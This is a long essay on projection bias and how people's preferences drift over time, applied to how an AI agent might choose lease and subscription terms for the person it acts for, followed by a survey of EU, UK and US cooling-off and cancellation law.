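Weather affects even purchases as expensive as cars. Busse, Pope and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases*, examined more than 40 million vehicle transactions. They found that the weather at the time of purchase strongly affected whether people chose a convertible or a four-wheel drive, even though buyers would drive the car through several winters and summers.

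The evidence that comes closest to a contract decision is from health insurance in China. *Something in the Air* (Chang, Huang and Wang, 2018) compared daily sales with daily air pollution. When pollution rose by one standard deviation, a typical day-to-day swing, sales that day rose by 7.2%. Buyers could then cancel at no cost during a cooling-off period. If the air during that period was one standard deviation cleaner than on the day of purchase, they were 4.0% more likely to cancel. One day's air quality hardly changes anyone's lifetime need for insurance.

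Chang and colleagues think projection bias and salience could each explain the insurance evidence. Salience here means that smog draws people's attention to their health that day without giving them a false idea of what they will want later. More recent work has made the evidence harder to interpret. Chen, Yuan and Zhang, in *Public Pollution Information and Private Health Insurance Purchase*, studied China's gradual introduction of public, real-time pollution readings. Once the readings became public, higher pollution made households more likely to buy private health insurance, so the published information appears to matter as well as the pollution itself.

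The strongest challenge comes from Jaimie Lien and colleagues, whose work is reported in CUHK Business School's *Does Air Pollution Prompt People to Purchase Insurance?* Using data on nearly 2 million policies in almost 260 Chinese cities between 2012 and 2016, they found that dirty air changed when people bought critical illness cover but not how many eventually bought it. They also surveyed more than 1,000 people and found no sign that residents expected future air to resemble today's. Media coverage of pollution explained the timing best, and they conclude that smog reminds people of a real need for insurance.

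The survey asked about the air, which doesn't test for projection bias. In the model of Loewenstein and colleagues, a buyer can predict the air perfectly and still overrate how much she will care about insurance once it clears. The timing result is a more serious problem for the projection bias explanation, because the bias should lead to extra purchases, like the tent, and not just earlier ones. On the other hand, if pollution only reminded buyers of a real need, they would have little reason to cancel when the sky turned blue. The two teams studied different groups of policies, so each may be right about its own, but the evidence for projection bias is stronger for coats than for insurance.

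If smog made an agent's principal want an insurance policy that she will not care about next month, the agent should delay buying it, but if the smog reminded her of something she had been putting off, the agent should buy the policy.

### How much people change over the years

People seem to underestimate how much they will change over the years that a lease or a savings plan runs. In 2013, the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson published six studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. People of every age said that they had changed a good deal in the past ten years and would change much less in the next ten. The psychologists called this the end-of-history illusion because people seem to think that their personal history has just ended.

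The researchers usually split people into two groups. Everyone described themselves as they were now. One group also described themselves as they had been ten years earlier, and the other as they expected to be in ten years. The past and present descriptions differed more than the present and future ones did, in personality, values and tastes in things like music, food and holidays.

Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, pointed out that the evidence from Quoidbach and his colleagues compares forecasts of change with memories of it. Nobody followed the forecasters for ten years to see how much they changed, so people might be right about the future and exaggerate how different they used to be. Quoidbach and his colleagues did compare their figures with a study that had followed people for about a decade, but that study used a different personality test.

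He also relayed a subtler objection, that people can reasonably predict no change even when they are certain to change. Suppose a woman knows she will become either 10 points more outgoing or 10 points less, but has no idea which. Her best single forecast is that she will stay the same. An agent can run into the same problem if it asks her whether she will still want the flat in two years. If she thinks it 60% likely, her best answer is "yes", which doesn't tell the agent about the 40% chance that she won't.

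The study closest to buying decisions was also the weakest. People said they would pay 61% more to see their current favourite band in ten years than others would pay to see their old favourite today. But the second group knew how the later albums had turned out, and may have seen the band several times since. Jarrett reasonably doubts that the comparison was fair.

*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) followed the same people over time, as the critics had asked. One panel of 155 college students answered questions twice, a year apart. A second panel of 203 students about to graduate answered before graduation and four months later. At the start, everyone rated their personality and values and predicted how they would answer next time. At the end, they gave new ratings and tried to recall the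 old ones. The second panel also took a short general-knowledge quiz each time.

People predicted less change than actually occurred, with an effect size of d = −0.72. (The d measures a gap in standard deviations; researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.) They also remembered less change than had occurred, at d = −0.51. The critics were right to distrust memory, but they had feared that people would remember too much change. Because people remember too little, comparing forecasts with memories makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are. In these panels, that comparison gave a gap of only −0.18.

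People mostly failed to predict changes for the worse. On one personality measure, scored from 0 to 100, students whose traits got worse over the year fell by about 12 points on average, though they had predicted a rise of nearly 4. Those who improved gained about 13 points and had predicted about 8. Part of this contrast is automatic, because if everyone expects to improve a little, the predictions of those who decline will be further off. Still, it suggests that a principal may foresee that she will get fitter and earn more, but overlook the possibility that she will stop going to the gym or lose her job.

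The −0.72 may also overstate how much people underestimate change. When someone rates herself twice, the two answers differ a little even if she hasn't changed, and this noise is counted as actual change. Her prediction contains little of this noise, because she makes it in the same sitting as her first rating. Molouki and colleagues used a five-item personality test and a ten-item one. The ten-item test gives steadier answers, with a correlation of 0.92 between scores two weeks apart, compared with 0.80 for the five-item test. It was also the only measure on which people did not clearly underestimate how much they would change.

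The participants were about 22 on average, an age at which people may change unusually fast, and even the longer panel covered only one year, while a lease might last three. The participants also made no purchases. Molouki and colleagues studied personality and values rather than tastes because it is easier to judge whether changes in them are improvements. But a tenant can become more conscientious without wanting a different flat, and people often come to want a different flat without becoming more conscientious.

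Some older figures cover a repeated purchase, cigarettes, over several years. Loewenstein and colleagues report that among American high school students who smoked less than a cigarette a day, 15% thought they might still be smoking in five years, but 42% were. These students were young, and some of their error may have been overconfidence about quitting rather than misjudgment of what they would want.

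The University of Miami's *Why people struggle to predict their own future decisions* (2026) describes an experiment by Chad Kendall and Anujit Chakraborty in which most people could not use foresight about their own later choices to make better decisions now. The experiment tested planning rather than taste, but an agent that asks "will you use this?" depends on the person's foresight about both their choices and their tastes. In *HorizonBench* (2026), people repeatedly rate 52 preferences, including food, activities and daily routines, and forecast their own ratings for every later survey. If projection bias is at work, their forecasts should change less over time than their actual ratings. This would test the bias on everyday preferences, which are much closer than personality scores to what an agent buys. Neither project repeats the snack experiment or the catalogue study.

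### When an agent acts on one mood

An AI agent doesn't get cold, hungry or tired, which gives it an advantage over a human helper. In *An Experiment on Interpersonal Projection Bias*, people's own tiredness affected their guesses about how much work others would be willing to do. A tired friend who helps someone choose a gym may therefore add a second error to her own misjudgment of what she will want later.

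The principal's error is already in the instruction when the agent receives it, so even an unbiased agent can act on it. Suppose she writes on a bright Sunday in January that she wants two years at the gym with the big pool, but by June she no longer wants the membership. An agent that fairly compares every gym in town will still find her an excellent price on it, and will do so within minutes, before her enthusiasm has had time to fade.

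An agent that is always available also gives the woman with the tent more chances to commit. Before, she had to walk past a shop, but now she can use the agent to act on any good mood, at any hour. The calculation for the twenty visits then applies to every contract she might sign.

The agent can remember her other days better than she can. The right value for the tent was its average over many days, and an agent with a year of messages might estimate that average instead of relying on today's value. But the messages are also biased, because people bring up swimming when they feel like swimming. If she mentions it only on the one day in ten when she longs for it, the agent has a year of evidence about those days and none about the rest. Entry logs and usage figures are better evidence because they also show the days when she stayed at home.

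People make the same error when they cancel. After a cold, crowded evening at the pool, she may tell her agent to end a gym membership that she has enjoyed for a year. This does little harm if she can rejoin the next day on the same terms, but if she was paying an old price that the gym no longer offers, she can't get it back.

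## Estimating how long the principal will want it

The 27-year-old woman tells her agent that she will want the city flat for all three years. Projection bias gives the agent a reason to doubt her. To decide how long a lease to look for, it also needs to estimate how likely she is to still want the flat after one, two and three years.

A sensible way to make this estimate is to start by looking up how long people like her keep such a flat, a figure that forecasters call a base rate. Next, the agent adjusts that figure for her own history and what she says about the future, and then for events that it already knows may be coming. It ends with a range, because each step involves some guessing.

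### How long tenants stay

Leases are the easiest commitment to start with, because governments count how often people move. *English Housing Survey 2024 to 2025* (Ahmed, Oswald and Ridley-Johnson, 2026) reports that 21% of households in England headed by someone aged 16 to 34 had been in their home for less than a year. The figure was 6% for ages 35 to 64 and 2% for people over 65. The Boston Fed (2025) found a similar pattern in the United States, where households headed by someone aged 25 to 29 move most often.

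According to the property company Redfin, 25.6% of American renters of all ages in 2023 had moved in within the past year. *Impact of new development on renter mobility in a changing housing market*, from the American housing industry body NMHC, gives 18.3% for 2024. One in five a year is therefore a reasonable starting estimate for a 27-year-old tenant, though it may be a little low for someone that young.

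An old base rate can be badly wrong. NMHC's figure for 1981 was 37.2%, twice as high. Among all Americans, about 20% moved each year in the 1960s and 11% did in 2024, according to Axios' *Fewer people are moving* (2025). A figure can also change because the mix of people it covers has changed. English private renters had been in their homes for an average of 3.7 years in 2010–11 and 4.7 years in 2024–25. Resolution Foundation's *Housing Outlook Q2 2026* (2026) suggests that this may be because more of them are now young families. If so, the higher average is no reason to predict a longer stay for a childless tenant.

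The 4.7 years, which also appears in *Housing history and future housing* (2025), measures how long people have been in their homes so far, so it doesn't show that a three-year lease is safe. A survey on any given day is more likely to catch a long stay than a short one. If one flat has the same tenant for ten years, and another has ten tenants who stay a year each, the eleven tenancies last 1.8 years on average. A surveyor who calls on a random day will typically find one tenant who has been there for five years and another who has been there for six months, an average of 2.75 years. Someone about to sign a lease could turn out like any of the eleven tenants, so the surveyor's average is too high an estimate of how long she will stay.

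People also move out for reasons other than no longer wanting the flat. In *English Housing Survey 2024 to 2025* (Popa and Ray, 2026), 63% of private renters whose tenancy had ended in the past year said they had wanted to move, and 14% said the landlord had asked them to leave. Renters could give several reasons. Among people who went from one private rental to another, 24% wanted a larger home and 23% moved for a job. Both count as preference drift here. The 9% who wanted somewhere cheaper may have been reacting to prices.

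Counting only the 63% lowers the rate from one in five to about 13% a year. Neither figure includes tenants who wanted to go but stayed because moving cost too much, since a survey of moves can't count them. Including the other 37% and omitting these tenants bias the one-in-five rate in opposite directions, so an agent may as well keep it as a rough estimate.

For subscriptions the second error is probably larger. A gym can count monthly cancellations, but a member who lost interest in March and cancelled in September looks satisfied for six months. Counting early withdrawals from a locked savings account similarly misses savers who want their money back but won't pay the charge.

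### The drift rate and the survival curve

The drift rate, h, is the chance that a principal who still wants something stops wanting it in a given month. To want it after t months, she has to get through every one of those months without losing interest. If h is the same each month, the chance of that is:

S(t) = (1 − h)ᵗ

A graph of S(t) over time is called a survival curve, because medical researchers use such curves to show how long patients live. With a drift rate of 3% a month, 69% of people still want the thing after a year and 48% after two years. Half of them lose interest by month 23, but the average time until they lose interest is 1/h, or 33 months, because a few people stay interested for many years.

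The formula also works for years. If tenants have a 20% chance each year of no longer wanting their flat, 64% still want it after two years and 51% after three.

h is rarely constant. If 25.6% of American renters left every year, however long they had been there, then in a stable market about 23% would have been in the same home for at least five years. Redfin found 33.6%, so renters who have already stayed for a while seem less likely to leave.

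This can happen even if nobody's own drift rate changes. Suppose that half of a gym's new members lose interest at 10% a month and the other half at 1%. The average in the first month is 5.5%. After a year, most of the first half have lost interest, so the members who are still interested come mostly from the second half and their average drift rate is about 3.2%. An agent that assumed 5.5% throughout would expect 26% of the original members to be interested after two years, but 43% would be. The agent would therefore turn down two-year contracts that suit many people.

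A novelty that wears off has the same effect on the curve, since most of the loss comes early. Events with a known date produce a sudden drop instead. For example, a student might have a 1% chance each month of no longer wanting her flat, and an 80% chance of leaving town when she finishes her degree in month 21. The chance that she still wants the flat is 82% after 20 months and about 16% after 24, so the last four months of a two-year lease reduce that chance more than the first 20 do.

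When h varies, the agent multiplies the separate months together:

S(t) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ)

The agent usually has too little data to make a separate estimate for each month. Three estimates are often enough: one for the first few months, one for later months, and one for any month with a known event.

### How much people change in general

When nobody has measured how long people keep a thing, an agent might fall back on research into how people change as they age. In the largest recent study, *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (2026), Wright, Krämer and colleagues combined eight long-running panels, covering 166,971 people in four countries, and traced the average level of 32 characteristics from age 15 to 90. They also asked 887 Americans how much they thought these characteristics change. Respondents rated personality as more stable than almost anything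 else on the list, but in the panels it changed about as much as life satisfaction or income.

These changes are large over a lifetime but tiny over the length of a phone contract. How often people exercise fell by 1.46 standard deviations between ages 15 and 90, one of the steepest declines that Wright and colleagues found. That averages 0.02 standard deviations a year, or 0.04 over a two-year gym membership, so ageing will hardly ever be the reason a member stops going. Over a fifteen-year savings plan, the same rate would add up to 0.29, which an agent should take seriously.

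An average can also hide large individual changes. In Communications Psychology's *Peer Review File* for the study, the reviewer Aaron Peikert gave the example of a trait that rises by one standard deviation in half the population and falls by one in the other half, leaving the average unchanged. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that average trajectories miss such differences, and note that life events have small and inconsistent effects on average. An agent should still allow for a baby changing what a tenant wants, because she may need a second bedroom even if her personality stays the same.

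The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack doubts that much of the measured change comes from ageing. In Replication Index's *Personality Development is in the Eye of the Beholder*, he criticises a 2024 paper by Seifert, Rohrer and Schmukle that relied partly on a German panel. Everyone in the panel aged eight years between 2005 and 2013, but they also lived through the same history. He argues that if ageing had caused the changes, young and old people should have changed at different speeds, but they changed almost in parallel. The changes were also small, often 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations, while the youngest and oldest generations differed in openness by about 0.7.

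He was criticizing a different paper, but his objection partly applies to Wright and colleagues, whose eight panels included the same German one. Their model treats steady long-run trends as effects of age and irregular ups and downs as effects of history or generation, so a slow cultural shift could look like ageing. No statistical method can fully separate age, history and generation, because a person's age is always the current year minus her year of birth. *Beyond Age and Generations* used weaker assumptions on data from more than two million people and concluded that all three probably contribute.

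An agent can ignore this dispute when making a two-year contract, since both sides find little average change from one year to the next. The cause matters more for a fifteen-year plan, because people will keep ageing, but a cultural trend from 2005 to 2013 may have stopped or reversed.

Studies of values are closer to what people want. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people for twelve years and found that values changed mainly among the youngest generation. The median correlation between a person's ranking of nine values in 2008 and their ranking in 2020 was 0.70. For a quarter of people it was below 0.47, and a few had nearly reversed their ranking.

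Some of that apparent change is noise. Leijen and colleagues also compared people with one another on each value, and the correlation averaged 0.53 after one year and 0.44 after twelve. If the first year's drop below 1 had been real change, and had continued at the same pace, almost no correlation would have been left after twelve years. Most of that drop must be the same noise in repeated answers that affected the student panels. An agent that asks its principal about her tastes every month will get noisy answers too, so it shouldn't treat every change in her answers as a change in her tastes.

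An agent can learn little about what a 27-year-old will want later by looking at what 40-year-olds want now. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues, 2025) analysed the values of 80,814 people who had taken an online quiz to find out which Star Wars character they resembled. Using all twenty answers, its models could pick the older of two random people about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Accuracy reached 70% only for people more than twenty years apart in age, and even those differences may reflect when people were born rather than how they changed as they aged.

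Appetite for risk matters for long savings products, and the two studies of values had slightly different findings on it. Gvirtz and colleagues found no clear link between age and appetite for risk once they had accounted for the other answers. Over the twelve years of the Dutch study, the youngest generation came to care less about excitement. Neither study covered financial risk, so an agent shouldn't move a saver into safer funds just because she has turned 40.

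### Correcting her own forecast

The principal's own prediction can add something that no group figure contains. Before using it, the agent can try to remove the projection bias by turning the formula from the previous section around, with ũ again for her prediction and α for the strength of the bias:

u(later) = (ũ − α × u(now)) / (1 − α)

Suppose a month of gym membership is worth $60 to her now, and she predicts that it will be worth $45 in June. With α at 0.5, the corrected value is (45 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5, or $30. If the gym costs $40 a month, membership in June is worth the price by her own forecast but not by the corrected one.

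The trouble is that the agent doesn't know α, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Strength of the bias (α) | Corrected value for June | Effect of a $5 error in her prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $39 | $7 |
| 0.5 | $30 | $10 |
| 0.7 | $10 | $17 |
| 0.9 | −$90 | $50 |

As α nears 1, her prediction reflects little besides how she feels today. The formula magnifies the small part that concerns June, along with any error, and can produce absurd values such as −$90 for a month of swimming. At exactly 1, the formula divides by zero because her prediction contains no information about June.

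Borrowing α from an experiment is also risky. The Amsterdam snack choices implied an α of roughly 0.3 to 0.4, but they concerned hunger, which people had felt thousands of times. Someone who has never belonged to a gym may be much worse at imagining her second winter there, or she may already know that she quits things.

The agent often doesn't need an exact value for α. In this example, the corrected value falls below the $40 fee whenever α is above 0.25, so the agent only has to judge whether her bias is likely to be stronger than that. The snack experiment gives it some reason to think so. If α would have to be 0.8 to change the decision, the agent should leave her forecast alone.

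The agent can also learn her α over time by recording her predictions and checking them. If she turns out to value swimming at $30 in June, she predicted half of the fall and her α was 0.5. One check proves little, and her α for gym forecasts may not apply to flats. Even so, a record of these checks would be better evidence about her than strangers' choices between crisps and fruit.

### Putting the estimate together

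For the flat, the agent starts with the drift rate for tenants as a group, which is one in five a year. It can treat this as if it had already watched her for five years and seen her stop wanting one flat. The choice of five years is a judgement, and the agent should use more years the more alike tenants are.

In the six years since she left home, she has moved out of three flats, but one of those moves doesn't count as a change of mind because the landlord sold the building. Adding her record to the group's gives 1 + 2 changes of mind in 5 + 6 years, or 27% a year. At that rate, the chance that she still wants the flat after two years is 0.73², or 53%. Giving the group figure the weight of ten years instead of five would raise this to 56%, so the choice of weight makes little difference here.

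She says she is sure about this flat. If she was just as sure about the last two, that shouldn't change the estimate much.

The agent should also account for the chance that she gets a dog. Some of the tenants behind the base rate got dogs and left, so to avoid double counting, it should adjust only for how much more likely she is to get one than they were. Suppose it estimates that difference at 30 percentage points over two years, and thinks a dog would make her want a garden nine times out of ten. That removes 27% of the remaining 53%, which leaves a 39% chance that she still wants the flat at 29.

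The 30 points are the weakest number in the calculation. With 10 points, the chance of drift by 29 is 52%, and with 50 points it is 71%. The agent should therefore report something like "between 50% and 70%" rather than 61%. In the earlier lease example, where her later self had a third of the weight, the two-year and three-year leases scored the same at a 50% chance of drift. Across the whole range, the shorter lease scores better or about the same, so a more precise forecast would be of little use. If the range had run from 30% to 70%, it would have been worth asking her more about the dog.

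### Judging a person by a group

Every choice of term rests on a forecast of how long the principal will want it. If a tenant says she wants three years and the agent ignores how long similar tenants stay, it is assuming that her preferences won't change. That assumption is much less likely to be right than a forecast based on those tenants. She may still resent hearing that people like her tend to leave after two years, and some people will find such forecasts presumptuous.

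Discrimination is a more serious worry. Suppose an agent notices that women around 30 leave small flats sooner than men do, and so steers a woman of that age towards a shorter lease than it would suggest to a similar man. The shorter lease costs more, so she pays extra because other women had children and moved. This happens even though the agent, unlike an employer who makes the same guess, is trying to help her. If many agents did this, women would move more often because their leases were shorter, and later records would seem to confirm the forecast. A landlord who saw the forecast might also refuse her the flat.

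An agent can avoid most of this by leaving out sex and ethnicity and asking the principal about her plans. Whether she expects to have a child in the next two years is a better guide than her sex, and she can decline to answer. Age is harder to leave out. Young English households were about ten times as likely as those over 65 to have moved within the past year, so a single figure for both groups would be too low for the young and too high for the old.

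Age should still count for less as the agent learns more about her. Under the rule above, the group figure has a third of the weight once she has ten years of her own history. A 27-year-old tenant who has lived happily in one flat since she was 19 gets a drift rate of under 8% a year, close to the moving rate for people aged 35 to 64. The agent should tell her which group it started from and, if she objects to the comparison, use only her own record.

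## Finding out what it costs to leave

The agent estimates a 50% to 70% chance that the 27-year-old will stop wanting her city flat by age 29. How much that matters depends on what it would cost her to leave. A wrong forecast would do little harm if she could leave on two months' notice, but a great deal if she owed rent for the whole third year. The agent has to read both the contract and the law to find out, because the law sometimes gives her a way out that isn't in the contract, or voids one of the contract's charges.

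### What to look for in the contract

Sellers often scatter the exit terms across the contract, a price list and a page of general conditions. From all of these, the agent should be able to answer the following questions, or record that the documents don't answer them:

- How long is the minimum term, and when does it start? It may run from delivery rather than signature, and an upgrade may restart it.
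- How much notice must she give, in what form, and from when does it count? Thirty days' notice that counts from the next billing date can mean almost sixty.
- Does the contract renew by itself? If so, for how long, at what price, and what is the last day to stop it?
- What does she pay if she leaves early? The charge may be a flat fee, a share of the remaining payments, or a percentage that falls each year.
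- How far can the seller raise the price during the term, and may she leave if it does?
- Can she transfer, sublet, pause or downgrade the contract instead of ending it?
- What else does she lose by leaving? Examples include stored photos, a phone number, a loyalty discount and a deposit.

Suppose the gym from the first section uses this clause:

> Membership lasts 24 months, then renews for 12 months at a time unless the member gives written notice at least 60 days before the current period ends. A member who leaves early pays half the monthly fees left in the current period and, during the first 24 months, the joining fee we waived. We may raise the monthly fee every January by inflation plus 4%.

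If she joins on 1 January 2027, the first period ends on 31 December 2028 and her last day to give notice is 1 November 2028. With inflation at 3%, the $40 fee rises to $42.80 in the second year and about $45.80 in the third. The first two years therefore cost about $994, compared with $960 at the advertised price. If she misses the notice deadline, she can still leave before the period ends by paying the $60 joining fee plus half of any remaining payments. If she waits until the membership has renewed, leaving immediately costs half of twelve payments of $45.80, or about $275.

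It is unclear whether "the monthly fees left" include the January rise. If she leaves after ten months, half of them comes to $280 at the current fee, or $297 with the rise. Courts in the EU and the UK resolve such ambiguities in the consumer's favour, but asking the gym before signing is easier. The agent should also ask about illness, moving away and transferring the membership to a friend, since the clause covers none of them.

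The cost of leaving changes every month, so the agent should work it out for each month instead of giving a single figure. Leaving after six months costs $420, compared with $720 for paying to the end. After a year the figures are $300 and $480, and after eighteen months they are $180 and $240. These figures exclude price rises and the value of her time. With three payments left, both options cost $120, and from then on leaving early saves nothing unless she has missed the deadline to stop the renewal.

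The exit cost also includes the person's own time, which an agent can reduce. The occasional swimmer in the first section stayed because leaving would have cost her $30 more than staying, but $40 of her exit cost was the value of her time. If an agent writes the letters, leaving becomes the better choice.

### The European Union

A cooling-off right is a legal right to withdraw from a contract within a set period without giving a reason. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most contracts they make online, by phone or on their doorstep. The period starts on the day of the contract for a service and on the day of delivery for goods. If the seller doesn't tell the customer about this right, she has up to twelve more months to withdraw. If she withdraws from a service she asked to start at once, she pays for the part she has used.

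How an agent signs a contract can determine whether the person it acts for has the right to withdraw. A woman who joins a gym at its reception desk usually can't withdraw, but she can if her agent signs the same contract on the gym's website.

A customer can lose her 14-day right to cancel during a free trial, before she has paid anything. In 2023, in a case about the online tutoring company Sofatutor, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a customer whose free trial turns into a paid subscription gets the 14 days only once, at the start of the trial, unless the company didn't tell her clearly that she would have to pay later. With a 30-day trial, the agent should treat the last day of the trial as the deadline for cancelling.

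Withdrawing is easier than it was. Since 19 June 2026, Article 11a of the directive has required companies that sell through a website or app to provide a withdrawal function there. The customer enters her name and identifies the contract, then confirms with a second button, and the seller must send her a receipt with the date and time. Busch points out that this rule assumes a person clicking through a screen. Some agents deal with a seller's computers directly, through an application programming interface (API), and never encounter the button. He raises the possibility of an equivalent "withdrawal API" for them.

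Freshfields' *Digital Fitness Check and Digital Fairness Act Part 7* (2025) points out that the directive has no matching function for a customer who wants to cancel later. Freshfields also cites a 2023 survey in which 40% of consumers found that the design of a website or app made cancelling very difficult.

Some countries have filled the gap themselves. ECC-Net, a network of European consumer centres, reports that Germany and France require a cancel button on websites that sell subscriptions. French traders must also warn customers between one and three months before a contract renews, and Italian traders at least 30 days before. An agent therefore needs to know which country's law governs the contract as well as what the directive requires.

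EU-wide rules may follow. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission published a proposed regulation, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), to replace 27 national versions of the rules on unfair commercial practices. Under the proposal, a free trial could become a paid contract only if the seller had reminded the customer and she had actively accepted (Nordqvist, 2026, *EU proposal would require consent before a free trial*). Sellers would also have to send reminders before renewals and let customers cancel online in a few clicks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*).

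None of this is law yet. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says that Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions, and that the rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force. Bergmann (2026), in *EU plant Digital Fairness Act*, expects the negotiations to take years, as they usually do. An agent that signs a two-year contract in December 2026 should assume that the proposal won't help its principal leave.

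### The United Kingdom from January 2027

The UK kept the 14-day right for distance sales when it left the EU, and it is about to add rights for subscriptions under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Lewis Silkin's *The Consumer Law Revolution continues* (2026) reports that the start date for the new rights moved from spring 2026 to spring 2027 and was then brought forward to January 2027. The draft *Consumer Subscription Contracts (Cancellation and Information) Regulations 2026* set it at 1 January 2027, subject to approval by both Houses of Parliament.

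The new rights apply only to contracts that begin on or after that date. An agent asked in mid-December to buy a year's subscription should therefore consider waiting until New Year's Day, unless a discount that ends sooner is worth more than the extra rights.

Sellers will have to give customers clearer information before they sign, send regular reminders and make leaving easier, according to *UK PM plans end to 'subscription traps'* (Mann, 2026). Customers will also get a new 14-day cooling-off period when a trial turns into a paid contract or a long contract renews. Customers who cancel during this period get a proportionate refund, and they can't waive this right, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Businesses objected that people would binge and then cancel, but the government decided that consumer protection mattered more.

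The cooling-off period at the start of a contract is weaker for digital content. Subscription Compass' *Digital subscriptions and apps* summarises the draft regulations, under which a customer can lose this period as soon as the supply begins if she agreed to this beforehand. An agent that ticks the consent box so she can watch a film tonight may be giving up her 14-day right to leave a year-long contract, and it should at least tell her so.

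The Act also defines a subscription narrowly. According to the text in Subscription Compass' *What counts as a subscription contract under the new UK rules?*, the contract must already give the consumer a right to end it with no more than a nominal penalty, and a right to stop it renewing counts. A two-year gym contract that has a heavy exit fee and expires without renewing gives her neither right, so it appears to fall outside the new rules. The specimen clause falls inside them because she can stop the renewal. But the rules mainly cover trials, renewals and ways of leaving, so an agent shouldn't expect them to remove the fee for leaving in month ten.

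### The United States

American consumers have no general right to cancel an online purchase. The Federal Trade Commission's cooling-off rule gives them three business days to cancel sales made at home or at temporary locations such as hotel rooms and fairgrounds, but it doesn't cover online purchases.

In 2024 the FTC adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have required sellers to make cancelling as simple as signing up. The Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit struck it down on 8 July 2025, six days before its main requirements were due to take effect. The FTC had not published the preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives required for any rule with an annual effect on the economy above $100 million. The court objected only to the procedure, so the FTC can try again.

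The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 still applies. An online seller that charges customers automatically until they object must disclose the terms before taking payment details, get the customer's express informed consent, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The act doesn't define "simple", which is one reason the FTC wanted a more detailed rule. Even so, in September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims under the act about how it enrolled people in Prime and how hard it made leaving.

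State laws often go further. For contracts made, amended or extended since July 2025, California requires sellers to let customers cancel the same way they signed up, remind them once a year what they are paying for, and warn them before a price rise. In January 2026 New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, ordered the city's consumer protection department to act against subscription traps. Such enforcement may improve sellers' behaviour, but it doesn't give New Yorkers a cooling-off period that their agents could rely on.

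### Contracts that fall outside

The exceptions to cooling-off rights include some of the most expensive commitments a person makes.

| Right | Length | Main contracts outside it |
|---|---|---|
| EU withdrawal right | 14 days | Renting a home; hotels, car hire and events on set dates; made-to-order goods; digital content once it starts with the buyer's consent; investments whose price moves with the market |
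| UK subscription rights | 14 days at the start, and again after a trial or a long renewal | Contracts made before 2027; utilities; telecoms; insurance and financial services; prescriptions; some heritage memberships |
| US federal cooling-off rule | 3 business days | Purchases online, by phone or at the seller's usual premises; insurance; securities; property |
| US state "free-look" periods | Usually 10 to 30 days | Most things other than insurance and annuities |

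The UK exclusions come from draft government guidance quoted in Subscription Compass' *UK subscription rules January 2027*. A contract that isn't covered by one right may still be covered by another. For example, the new subscription rights don't apply to British phone contracts, but a customer who signs one online can normally withdraw within 14 days under the older rules for distance sales.

### Why fourteen days do little against drift

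There is little evidence on how often people use cooling-off rights. In *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014), the law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed American businesses that must tell customers about such a right and found that few customers used it. Most may have been happy with what they had bought, or they may have overlooked the right, forgotten the deadline or already grown attached to the purchase. The Chinese insurance buyers described earlier did cancel more often when the air cleared, so a cooling-off period can undo some purchases made in a passing mood.

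Two weeks is a sensible length for that purpose, since many moods pass in a few days. An agent can make the right more useful by noting the deadline when it signs and asking her, a few days before the right expires, whether she would sign again.

Drift usually comes after the first 14 days. If her chance of losing interest in a gym is 3% a month, she has a 52% chance of losing interest within two years, but only a 1.4% chance of doing so in the first 14 days. The right would help about one in 37 of the people who stop wanting the membership within two years. Interest may fade faster at the start, as in the earlier example where half of a gym's new members lose interest at 10% a month and the rest at 1%, but even then the right would help only about one in 22.

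Lengthening the period to a month would roughly double these small numbers. The new British right works better because it applies later, when a trial ends or a contract renews. But a member who loses interest in month four of a one-year contract may still have to pay for the other eight months.

### Limits on long contracts

Rules that limit how long a contract can bind a customer give more protection when her preferences change. The European Electronic Communications Code, a 2018 EU directive, caps the minimum term of most consumer phone and internet contracts at 24 months. After an automatic renewal, the customer can leave at any time with at most one month's notice. She can also leave without a fee if the operator changes the terms to her disadvantage, with a few exceptions. If she keeps a subsidised handset when she leaves, the operator can charge her only the handset's remaining value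 or the remaining service fees, whichever is smaller.

German law applies a similar limit to many other services. For contracts made since March 2022, a company's standard terms can't set a first period of more than two years, and after that the customer can leave on a month's notice. A twelve-month renewal, like the one in the specimen clause, is void in such a contract.

In *Office of Fair Trading v Ashbourne Management Services* (2011), the English High Court considered gym contracts with minimum terms of up to three years. The judge found that the average customer overestimates how much she will use a gym, and that unforeseen circumstances may make using it impractical or unaffordable. He held the longer minimum terms unfair because Ashbourne's business model took advantage of this. A British member with a two-year contract may therefore owe less than the exit clause states. Her agent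 shouldn't treat the saving as certain, though, because the ruling depended on the details of those contracts and she might have to argue the point with a debt collector.

Other laws let people leave after particular events. Under New York's law on health clubs, a member can cancel if she moves more than 25 miles from any of the club's branches, or if a doctor confirms that a disability will keep her away for over six months. This protects her against two of the abrupt changes described in the first section. It doesn't help a member who takes up cycling and loses interest in swimming, which is probably more common.

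### Leaving a lease

In England, the 27-year-old could no longer sign an ordinary three-year lease. On 1 May 2026, the Renters' Rights Act 2025 ended fixed terms for most private tenants, including those already in the middle of one. Their tenancies now run from one rent period to the next, and they can leave on two months' notice. If a tenant paying £1,200 a month wants to leave tomorrow, she owes at most about £2,400 in rent, plus up to another month's rent if her notice has to run to the end of a rent period, and she also has to cover her moving costs.

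She doesn't lose much security in exchange. The landlord can end the tenancy only on grounds set out in the Act, and during the first year can't end it in order to sell or move in. Her rent is less certain than under a three-year fixed-rent lease, because the landlord can propose an increase once a year. She can challenge an increase that goes above the market rate.

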